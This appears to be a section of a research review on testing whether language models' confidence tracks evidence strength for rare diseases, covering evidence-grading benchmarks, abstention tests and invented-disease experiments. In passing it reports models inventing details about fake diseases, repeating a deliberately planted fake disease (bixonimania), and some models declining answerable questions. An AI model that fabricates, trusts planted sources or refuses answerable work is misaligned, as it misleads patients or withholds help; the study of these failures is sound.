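The three case reports would start at low. They have no untreated comparison group, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who improved, so the risk of bias is high. The estimate is also very imprecise. All three patients improved, but the 95% Wilson interval for the share of patients who would improve runs from 44% to 100%. Either problem is enough to lower the grade to very low. Other kinds of evidence for the same claim might be graded as follows, although two raters can easily differ by a level.

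| Evidence that the drug prevents relapses | Starting grade | Reasons to lower it | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large, well-run randomized trials with similar results | High | None | High |
| One well-run randomized trial of 40 patients | High | Few patients | Moderate |
| One randomized trial of 40 patients who knew which treatment they were getting | High | Few patients, risk of bias | Low |
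| Three case reports | Low | No comparison group, very few patients | Very low |

GRADE also lets raters raise the grade of non-randomized evidence when the effect is very large. If nearly all untreated infants with a disease die within a year and nearly all treated ones survive, data from a few dozen patients can be convincing. This exception matters for rare diseases because some of their best treatments may never go through a randomized trial.

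Most treatment claims about ultra-rare diseases would probably still be graded "very low." That grade covers everything from a report on one patient to a series of 20, so an evaluator should also record the number of patients and the type of study.

### Grades that models state

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether language models can state how strong the evidence for a claim is. The study compiled 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and converted the ratings of 20,611 of them to a four-level scale like GRADE's. It tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general models, medical models and some trained to reason step by step.

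Each model read one claim at a time, without the studies behind it, and had to grade it "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". Six models either didn't follow the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade, so Tayebi Arasteh excluded them. The median accuracy of the other 16 was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt did not help. The correlation between the models' grades and the reference grades was about zero.

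For comparison, Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifiers' median accuracy was 47%. For claims with low or very low grades, they were more accurate than the models' stated grades, by about 40 percentage points without the worked examples and 33 points with them. For claims with moderate or high grades, whether the classifiers or the stated grades were more accurate depended on the prompt.

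Comparing these two accuracies makes the result look more impressive than it is. Of the 3,093 claims in the test set, 1,501 were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time, more often than the typical classifier. The AUROC is better evidence that the classifiers detected something. Its median was 0.72, compared with 0.45 when Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training.

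The reference grades are also rough. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by risk-of-bias score and graded the best group moderate, the middle group low and the worst group very low. One sentence about a trial's findings gives a model little basis for inferring where the trial ranks. Failing to reproduce these grades is therefore weaker evidence against the models than failing to distinguish a large trial from a case report would be.

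The study didn't test that distinction, because none of its six sources collects case reports. Nearly all of its "very low" claims are based on a randomized trial, which most claims about ultra-rare diseases lack.

### Whether models "know" how strong the evidence is

Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls to test whether the classifiers succeeded because the models represent the strength of the evidence but don't express it in their answers.

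| What the classifier used, and where it was tested | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, new claims from the same collection | 0.72 |
| Only the words and letter sequences in the claim | 0.79 |
| Activations, claims from a single source | 0.60 |
| Activations, clinical topics absent from training | 0.58 |
| Activations, a grading system absent from training | 0.52 |

A program that only counted words and letter sequences did better than classifiers using the activations of any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to these counts didn't improve the result for any model. Activations from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the best results of the 22, which would be surprising if the classifiers were measuring medical understanding.

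A classifier that used only the claim's length, the number of hedges and how common the words were did about 11 points worse than one that used the activations, so the signal reflected more than hedging. But the signal was specific to the collection. On a new grading system, the classifiers did no better than chance. On new topics, their AUROC ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. AUROC was highest for topics whose claims came mostly from one source, where the classifier could succeed by recognizing the source's style.

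Tayebi Arasteh also tried to change the models' behavior by shifting their activations in the direction that corresponded to the grade. This didn't change their stated certainty any more than a random shift did.

These results give little support to the idea that models represent the strength of the evidence. The classifiers mostly detected each source's vocabulary, which anyone can get from the text without examining the model's internals. A hospital could use a classifier to flag weakly supported claims (AUROC 0.69), but a word-counting program would do about as well. Either would need new training and testing before use on rare diseases.

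Tayebi Arasteh also reports that evidence strength and truth are separate signals inside the models. In a set of claims balanced so that the two were unrelated, the grade signal predicted truth no better than chance. But nearly all the low-grade claims in that set came from one source and the high-grade ones from others, so the signal may again have reflected a claim's source rather than its grade. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the balanced set supports only a limited conclusion and calls for claims whose grade and wording vary independently. Better prompts or other models, including commercial ones not tested in the study, might also produce better stated grades.

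### Judging studies that the model can read

A model may do better if it can read the studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), using a benchmark called MedEvidence. It draws on 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that summarizes the evidence on treatments.

Three annotators searched the reviews' abstracts for conclusions comparing a treatment with an alternative. They turned each conclusion into a question about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". "Insufficient data" meant that no study had enough data to analyze. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analyzed the data but could not reach a conclusion.

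The annotators then collected the studies that each conclusion was based on. They kept a question only if at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis came from studies whose available text gave the necessary figures. This left 284 questions based on 329 articles. The models received the full text of an article if its license allowed it and the abstract otherwise.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference". To a patient, "no difference" implies that researchers have tested the drug properly and found no benefit, while "uncertain effect" leaves open the possibility that it works.

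One question was about schools that tested pupils and staff every day after contact with a covid-19 case instead of sending them home for ten days. The only study found no significant difference in infections, but the Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited the study's main result without mentioning either problem.

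The models' accuracy also rose with the GRADE level that the reviewers had assigned. Polzak and colleagues interpret this trend as a lack of skepticism toward weak studies. Part of the trend could arise simply because the models avoided the answer "uncertain effect", which was correct mainly where the evidence was weak.

A more detailed prompt required the models to note each study's design and patients and to assign a level of evidence from a table that ranks case reports just above expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the strength of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

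MedEvidence recorded which answer each model chose but not how confident the model was. It also left out reviews that had found no eligible studies, a likely result for a very rare disease. All 24 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Changing the evidence and watching the confidence

Evaluators can test this more directly by changing the evidence and checking whether the model's confidence changes too. Two studies from August 2026 tried this with patient information and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

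In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases about people with memory problems caused by either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The cases covered five levels of evidence, from strongly favoring Alzheimer's to strongly favoring depression. At each level, some cases were clear, some included conflicting signs, and some lacked useful information such as cognitive test results. The model had to choose a diagnosis, give the probability that it was right, and say whether it needed more information.

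The main test used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and put each case to it in three formats. The table shows its average confidence.

| Evidence in the case | Clear | Conflicting signs | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer's | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Moderate for Alzheimer's | 85% | 73% | 69% |
| Evenly balanced | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Moderate for depression | 81% | 76% | 71% |
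| Strong for depression | 85% | 83% | 75% |

Confidence followed the strength of the evidence. It was highest for strong, clear cases and lowest for cases with balanced evidence and missing information. After adjusting for the balance of the evidence, Nazzal found that missing information lowered confidence by about five points, while conflicting signs had no separate effect.

However, the changes in confidence were too small. With two possible diagnoses and evenly balanced evidence, confidence should be close to 50%, but it was 64% to 71%. In the strong cases, the model was always right, yet its average confidence never exceeded 85%. It asked for more information in every balanced case, so these requests were more useful than its confidence percentages.

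The model did worst on cases that moderately favored Alzheimer's but included signs of depression. It got four of nine answers right, with an average confidence of 73%. This result shows where to look for a problem, but the nine answers came from just three cases, too few to estimate how large the problem is.

Nazzal also tested four other OpenAI models. GPT-5's confidence separated right from wrong answers well (an AUROC of 0.92), but GPT-5-nano's separated them poorly (0.64). GPT-5.5's confidence varied with the evidence, but the model made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. A test for current models would need cases hard enough to produce some errors.

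*When Confidence Fails* used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In the first experiment, the researchers added notes to the questions. The strongest note warned that there might not be enough information to make a diagnosis with certainty. In the second, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy without note → with strongest note | Confidence without note → with strongest note | Chose "insufficient information" after removal of the correct option | Average confidence after removal |
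|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 84% | 81% → 80% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 80% | 91% → 90% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 68% | 90% → 86% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% → 75% | 91% → 90% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 50% | 99% → 97% | 24% | 100% |

The notes barely changed the models' confidence. A well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same, because the notes didn't remove any clinical details and accuracy hardly changed. The study nevertheless treats the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. GPT-5's confidence stayed at roughly the right level, while the other four models were overconfident with or without a note.

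In the second experiment, most models chose a wrong option in more than 60% of cases, usually with high confidence. Only Llama-3-8B chose wrong options more often than GPT-5, but GPT-5's average confidence was 12 points lower than in the first experiment. This experiment still does not test how models respond to weak evidence, because the question contained as much information as before. A model able to identify the correct answer would have detected that it was missing from the options, which "insufficient information" does not describe well.

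The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they changed different things. Nazzal changed the facts about the patient, so the correct level of confidence changed too. *When Confidence Fails* changed a warning or the list of options, but not the facts. Nazzal also told the models to base their confidence only on the information provided. The choice of models can't fully explain the different conclusions, since both studies included GPT-5.

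Neither study tested whether confidence follows the strength of published research. In Nazzal's cases, the prompt contained all the evidence, so a model only had to weigh it. A model that answers a question about a rare disease without searching must also recall how much evidence exists.

### Tests on genetic diseases

None of these four studies sampled rare diseases. Some newer tests use data from ClinGen, a US resource in which experts grade the evidence that a gene causes a disease. The grades include "limited", "moderate" and "definitive", and many of the diseases are rare.

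*CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) used ClinGen's records to test eight models on published papers. One task drew on 2,155 pieces of experimental evidence about 860 diseases and used 336 of those pieces as test items. The model had to find the relevant experiments in a paper, sort them by type and score their strength. Each type has a standard score, which ClinGen's experts raise or lower if an experiment is unusually strong or weak. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were better than other models at finding relevant evidence but worse at telling weak evidence from strong.

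The strength of evidence may be harder for models to judge than its direction. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) found that models were good at recognizing whether an experiment suggested that a genetic variant was harmful. Judging how much the experiment should count was harder, because under ClinGen's rules even a dramatic result counts for little if the experiment was poorly controlled, and the weight also depends on details such as replication and whether the experiment matches the way the disease works.

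In the newest test, from October 2026, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues asked their own system, ClinGeX, and five others for an overall grade for each of 66 gene–disease pairs (*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*). ClinGeX runs on DeepSeek-V4 and follows written procedures for tasks such as searching databases and applying ClinGen's rules. It matched the experts' grade for 53% of the pairs, compared with 35.5% for the best of the others, the biomedical system Biomni.

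One gene-disease pair was SLC1A1 and dicarboxylic aminoaciduria, a disorder in which certain amino acids pass into the urine. The experts had graded the evidence for the link as limited. ClinGeX gave the same grade after scoring the genetic and experimental evidence separately, but Biomni graded the evidence as moderate and OpenAI's Deep Research graded it as definitive. A family that relied on Deep Research's answer could mistake a tentative link for an established cause.

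ClinGeX gave the same answer on repeated runs at least 88% of the time, although nearly half of its grades for gene–disease pairs were wrong. Checking whether repeated runs agreed would therefore have missed many of its errors.

A citation doesn't solve the problem either, because a source can support a claim and still be weak evidence. *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026) found that the literature supported 83% to 92% of a system's claims about genetic diseases, depending on the severity tier. But a single case report can fully support the statement that a disease causes hearing loss in some patients.

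These tests score the grades that systems assign, but they don't show whether a model becomes less confident that a gene causes a disease when the evidence is limited.

### A matched-claims test for rare diseases

An evaluator can test whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence by using sets of claims that differ in their evidence but not in their wording. The wording matters because models may estimate certainty from hedges or from the topic, as *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) notes. If claims based on trials mention "patients in the treatment group" and claims based on case reports mention "a 6-year-old girl", the model can distinguish them from those phrases alone.

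Names can give the answer away too, since a drug that has passed large trials is usually better known. Ideally, each drug and each disease should appear at every level of support. Here is an imaginary set of nine claims:

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Randomized trials | Case reports | No evidence |
| Drug B | No evidence | Randomized trials | Case reports |
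| Drug C | Case reports | No evidence | Randomized trials |

All nine claims have the same wording except for the names of the drug and the disease, as in "Drug A reduces the number of relapses in people with disease 1." The model can't tell how strong the evidence is from either name alone, so it has to know about the evidence for that drug in that disease.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose at least 50 diseases if possible, and record the prevalence class and number of PubMed articles for each.
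2. Find claims with strong, weak and no support, and arrange them so that each name appears at more than one level. Few ultra-rare diseases have a treatment that has been through a good trial. For these, use claims of the form "Variants in this gene cause this disease", because ClinGen has already graded many of them.
3. Have two people grade the evidence for each claim before they see the model's answers. For claims with no support, they should record where and when they searched.
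4. Write every claim in the same form, without hedges, numbers or descriptions of studies.
5. Train a word-counting program to predict the grades, and test it on diseases it has not seen. If it does better than chance, the wording or the names still give away the answer.
6. Present each claim in a new conversation. Ask for the probability that it is true and, in a separate conversation, for the strength of the evidence. If patients will use the model, also ask an ordinary question and score the wording of the answer.
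7. Repeat the test with the relevant papers in the prompt.

The two questions in step 6 should sometimes have very different answers. If good trials have shown that a drug doesn't work, the probability that it works should be low but the grade of the evidence should be high. Testing a few such claims will show whether the model gives the same answer to both questions.

The order of a model's confidence levels is easier to test than their exact values. When the evidence favors a claim, confidence should usually be higher with strong support than with weak support, and higher with weak support than with none. GRADE levels don't correspond to fixed probabilities, so the evaluator can't say that a claim with very low-grade evidence deserves exactly 30% confidence. A claim with no support may still be true, so the evaluator shouldn't mark it as wrong.

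The simplest score is the share of pairs in which the model gives higher confidence to the claim with stronger evidence, counting ties as half. A model that gives every claim 90% would score 50%. Suppose the evaluator compares one strongly supported and one weakly supported claim for each of 50 diseases, and the model gets 36 pairs right. Its score is 72%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 83%, so its confidence probably follows the evidence to some extent. If the same drugs appear in many pairs, the interval should be wider. The evaluator should also report the average difference in confidence, because a model could get every pair right with a difference of only one percentage point.

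Comparing the results with and without the papers helps to identify the cause of a failure:

| Confidence follows the evidence from memory | Confidence follows the evidence with papers supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model recalls the evidence and weighs it sensibly |
| No | Yes | The model doesn't remember the literature, so a search may help |
| No | No | The model doesn't weigh evidence well, and a search alone won't fix this |
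| Yes | No | The model may be judging by how familiar the combination is, or the papers may be distracting it |

The evaluator can test the last explanation by replacing a real trial in the prompt with an invented case report that reaches the same conclusion. If the model's confidence doesn't fall, it is probably responding to the conclusion or to what it learned in training rather than to the strength of the study.

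## Testing questions without an answer and diseases that do not exist

Some questions about rare diseases can't be answered, for example because no one has studied the matter or because the disease doesn't exist. Good scores on answerable questions don't show how a model will handle these, so evaluators need a separate set of unanswerable questions.

### Why a question has no answer

Four causes are common, and each calls for a different response.

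| Cause | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows (a *known unknown*) | "How many people with this disease live past 60?", when doctors have described only two patients | State that no figure exists, and describe what happened to the two patients |
| The premise is false | "Riley-Day syndrome is dominant, so which of us passed it on to our son?" | Correct the premise: the disease is recessive, so both parents normally carry the gene variant |
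| A needed detail is missing | "How much eculizumab should my son get for atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome?" | Ask for his weight, because children's doses depend on it, and refer the parent to his doctors for the dose |
| The answer may have changed since training | "Is there an approved drug for MOGAD?" | Look it up, or give the last known answer with its date |

A model that replied "I can't answer that" to all four questions would avoid making anything up, but the parents in the second example would still believe that the disease is dominant. Graders should record whether the response identified why the question can't be answered, not only whether the model abstained. They can tell a known unknown from a question with a missing detail by asking whether any further fact about the patient would settle the question.

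### AbstentionBench and MedAbstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of such questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, ranging from web searches to math problems. It covers all four causes and adds subjective questions. Its main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. *TIAR* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports 82% agreement. At these error rates, small differences between models' scores mean little.

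Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of general questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ, whose medical questions leave out details about the patient. A model can thus do very well on the first kind of question and still diagnose a patient without asking for a missing test result. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a firm answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Longer reasoning improved accuracy but did not improve abstention, and on some questions reduced it. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

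The likely cause is the reward used in training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding only success encourages guessing, as does the benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues examined.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues built MedAbstain, presented in *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026), from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions in two medical question sets. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an extra option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. To remove the fact, GPT-4.1-mini listed the important details in the question, picked the one whose loss would make the answer hardest to reach, and rewrote the question without it.

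Annotators then checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 and could still answer the other 11. Models from the Qwen family abstained on five of the 38 and two of the 11. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstained unnecessarily but often failed to abstain when they should have. The second conclusion is sound, but these few cases give no sign that the models could tell which questions had become unanswerable. Five of the seven abstentions (71%) were justified, whereas abstaining on questions at random would have been justified 78% of the time.

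Machcha and colleagues may have discouraged abstention by telling the models in the prompt that one option was correct and asking them to do their best to select it. Across the tested models, adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the key fact did. Switching on Qwen's "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. Machcha and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1 and don't report results by disease rarity.

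### Results from newer models

Later tests outside medicine partly update these findings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) again found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than versions trained only to follow instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on impossible or ambiguous instructions for robots, and GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels.

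The newest models can also make the opposite mistake and abstain when a question has an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test on satellite images, included 12 questions that could not be answered from the available evidence, and ran each one three times on every model. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. But GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra also abstained in 30% to 43% of runs on one group of answerable questions, mostly without looking at an image. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

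On the subset of questions that needed a map, the three cautious models were right in 85% to 98% of the runs they answered, compared with 76% to 78% for two models that rarely abstained. If models behaved the same way on questions about rare diseases, patients would get fewer wrong answers but would also miss many right ones.

The wording of a test can change abstention rates more than the choice of model does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a prompt format that offered open models a way to abstain raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A realistic setting had a smaller effect in the other direction in *DeclineCraft* (2026), where ten models correctly abstained on 57% of unanswerable questions asked on their own, but on 51% when the same questions were placed in a game player's situation. A test of short, bare questions may therefore make a chatbot look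 more careful than it would be with a parent who starts by describing a child's illness.

### Inventing details about an invented disease

Questions about invented diseases are convenient tests because there are no true details to give. *PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented terms and names, nearly half of them medical. It recombines parts of real terms into new ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and excludes any that appear in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens.

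Models were much better at rejecting an invented term when asked whether it existed. The table shows how often seven of the 21 models treated an invented term as real.

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
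| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to people who have just received a diagnosis, because they are more likely to ask what the disease means or how doctors treat it than whether it exists. Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma 4B accepted fewer invented medical terms than the general model it was based on (47% compared with 90%), but BioMistral 7B accepted more (76% compared with 67%).

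Some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are not clearly fictional. Levamisole, a deworming drug, can cause skin reactions, so a model could sensibly infer that the term refers to one, but *PhantomBench* would count that explanation as a hallucination. The researchers also read 64 abstentions and found false statements about related topics in 11 of them.

In the best-known medical experiment, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues hid one invented disease, symptom or test in each of a set of fictional patient descriptions. The chatbots routinely explained the invented detail as if it were real, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an account by the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai. Medical Economics (2025) reports that this happened at rates of up to 83%.

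The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. One of them told Mount Sinai that this nearly halved the errors. Respan, a software vendor, reports a drop of a third, from 66% to 44%, across six models and 300 descriptions. Respan also cites a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 accepted the false detail more often than GPT-4o (65% compared with 53%).

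Every description contained an invented detail, so the experiment could not show whether the warning also made the models doubt real details. A warning that halves the errors on invented diseases might be harmful if it also led a chatbot to dismiss real diseases.

These error rates also don't distinguish between harmless and dangerous inventions. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist. They found at least one unsupported element in 90% of responses, most often a citation they could not verify. By their own classification, only 13% of responses contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. The models' overall rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of serious errors ranged only from 10% to 16%.

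### Trusting a false source

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a "relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays its account of the chatbots' answers.

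The preprints contained obvious warnings. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated that the entire paper was made up. Three researchers in India missed the warnings too and cited the preprints as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*.

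In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out. A patient with a real rare disease might use a chatbot in the same way, after several common diagnoses have turned out to be wrong.

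The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat a planted falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The chatbots that described bixonimania were repeating what someone had written, and failed to judge whether the source was credible. The models in the study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, by contrast, had nothing to read about the invented terms and made up the details themselves.

A web search affects these two failures differently. Searching for an invented name usually finds nothing, and *PhantomBench* reports that commercial chatbots often abstained as a result. But a search for bixonimania in 2024 would have found the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers to training data collected from the web, but those answers appeared within months of the first blog posts, so some of the chatbots may have found the preprints by searching.

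An evaluator can test for the two failures separately:

- **Inventing details:** Switch off web search and ask about a name that appears nowhere.
- **Trusting a false source:** Put a fake article about the invented disease in the prompt, with clues such as a nonexistent university. In a separate conversation, supply a genuine case report about a real disease. The model should question the fake article and use the genuine one.

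*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* uses a similar pairing for common medical problems. In 500 patient scenarios, models get a genuine clinical guideline and an altered copy and must choose the more trustworthy one. Evaluators should supply fake articles only in the prompt, because posting them online could mislead patients and other researchers, as the *Cureus* paper shows.

### Calling a real disease fake

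A model's output can also cast doubt on a disease that exists. A mother who asks about her child's new diagnosis and reads that there is no such disease may distrust a correct diagnosis or delay treatment. The risk is greatest for diseases with the least literature and those first described after the model's training ended.

In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often rejected invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented terms correlated more strongly with those on rare real terms (0.76) than with those on common terms (0.32). *PhantomBench* concludes that invented terms can stand in for rare ones in tests of model behavior. The same result is a concern for rare diseases, because abstaining is right for an invented disease and usually wrong for a real one, so a model that treats the two alike will fail on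 one of them.

A model can often justify saying that it doesn't recognize a disease's name, but it rarely has grounds to say that the disease does not exist. A good way for it to respond to an unfamiliar name is to say that it doesn't recognize the name, ask about the spelling, and suggest looking it up in Orphanet.

### A test with invented and real names

A test needs equal numbers of invented disease names and real ultra-rare diseases to catch both errors. Suppose an evaluator asks three models "What is X, and how do doctors treat it?" for 50 invented names and 50 real diseases.

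| Model | Invented names it doubts | Real names it accepts | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every name | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Doubts every unfamiliar name | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 55% |
| Usually tells them apart | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% |

The second model would rank first on a test with only invented names, with a perfect score, but it accepts only five of the real diseases and would cast doubt on the other 45. Its average is barely better than the average of the model that accepts every name. Fifty names of each kind are enough to detect the problem, since the 95% interval for the second model's acceptance of real names is 4% to 21%, compared with 67% to 89% for the third model.

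A model may recognize a real disease's name but describe the wrong disease. The evaluator should therefore compare each description with Orphanet's and report how many real diseases the model described correctly, how many it described wrongly and how many it doubted existed. If the model also states the probability that each disease exists, the AUROC measures how well those probabilities separate real names from invented ones, regardless of how cautious the model is overall.

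Outside a test, far fewer than half the names people enter will be invented. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 are invented and the other 990 are real ultra-rare diseases. The third model would doubt nine of the invented names and 198 of the real ones. Only about 4% of its doubts would be correct, even though it did well on the test. This is a strong reason for a model to describe a doubtful name as unfamiliar and leave it to a database to establish whether the disease exists.

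### Building the question set

The following rules would avoid most of the problems in the existing tests.

1. **Check that invented names are unused.** Search for each one in Orphanet, in OMIM (a catalog of human genes and genetic diseases) and in PubMed, including alternative spellings and word orders. *PhantomBench* looked for exact matches in text that ends in 2023, so it could have missed newer names and variants. A clinical geneticist should also read the list for names that happen to describe something real.
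2. **Make the real names look similar.** If every invented disease is named after two doctors and every real one after an enzyme, a model can pass by noticing the pattern. The word-counting program from the matched-claims test can check for this.
3. **Ask about each name in several ways.** Include a direct question about whether the disease exists, a question that assumes it does, and a patient's story that mentions it in passing. Run the test with and without an instruction that offers a way to abstain, and report both results.
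4. **Date every known unknown.** Record when and where someone searched for an answer, and word the reference answer accordingly, for example "no published estimate as of December 1, 2026". Repeat the search before each test. If a new study has answered the question, move it to the answerable set.
5. **Pair each unanswerable question with an answerable version.** For a missing detail, the second version includes the detail. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does something similar with multiple-choice questions by presenting each one with and without the correct option, which separates needless abstentions from unjustified answers. Clinicians should confirm that removing the detail makes the question unanswerable, since it did not for 11 of the 49 MedAbstain questions that annotators checked.
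6. **Add questions before adding models.** In the orthodontic study, the same questions tended to cause serious errors in all five models (a correlation of 0.83). Results from five models on ten questions would therefore reveal little more than results from one model.
7. **Keep the questions private.** Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article explaining that it is fake, so a model could reject it from memory and still accept the next invented disease. Evaluators can publish their method and a few examples, but they should keep the remaining names offline and use services that don't train on their prompts.

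## Deciding when the model should withhold an answer

A calibrated model that assigns a 70% probability to a diagnosis still needs a rule for whether to give that diagnosis as its answer. Withholding it makes sense if a wrong diagnosis would lead to surgery, but makes less sense if a cheap blood test would soon reveal the mistake.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

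*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. With *L* = 4, the threshold is 80%, because at that accuracy the model gives four right answers for every wrong one, and their combined gain equals the penalty. The threshold is 50% when the penalty equals the gain (*L* = 1) and 90% when *L* = 9.

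Kalai and colleagues proposed putting such a rule in the prompt in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and that a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (They list a penalty of 2 points for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero to a patient. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the threshold is (*A* + *L*)/(1 + *L*) if abstaining is worth *A* points. With *L* = 4 again, if the patient can see a specialist next week who will probably find the answer, abstaining might be worth half a point, which raises the threshold to 90%. If the nearest specialist is in another country and the delay does harm, abstaining might be worth −1 point, which lowers the threshold to 60%. The same model should therefore answer more readily where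 patients have fewer alternatives.

The harm from a wrong answer, *L*, also depends on the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that affirming an unsupported scientific claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one, and gives the example of endorsing an ineffective treatment. A chatbot for rare diseases would need a higher confidence threshold for stating a drug dose than for naming a gene. Nobody can measure *L* precisely, so evaluators should report results for several values.

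### When the confidence is inflated

The threshold applies to the real probability of being right, which may be far from the stated confidence. The table below shows the results when a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses, the threshold is 80%, and each error loses 4 points. The model endorses all 100 diagnoses in every row.

| Diagnoses that are right | Points gained | Points lost | Total |
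|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 160 | −100 |
| 4 | 4 | 384 | −380 |

The accuracy in the last row is close to Qwen-32B's on ultra-rare diseases. In the last two rows, the rule does worse than never answering, which would score zero.

The rule should therefore use the model's measured accuracy on the same kind of disease at each level of stated confidence. If accuracy does not reach 80% at any level, the system should withhold every diagnosis.

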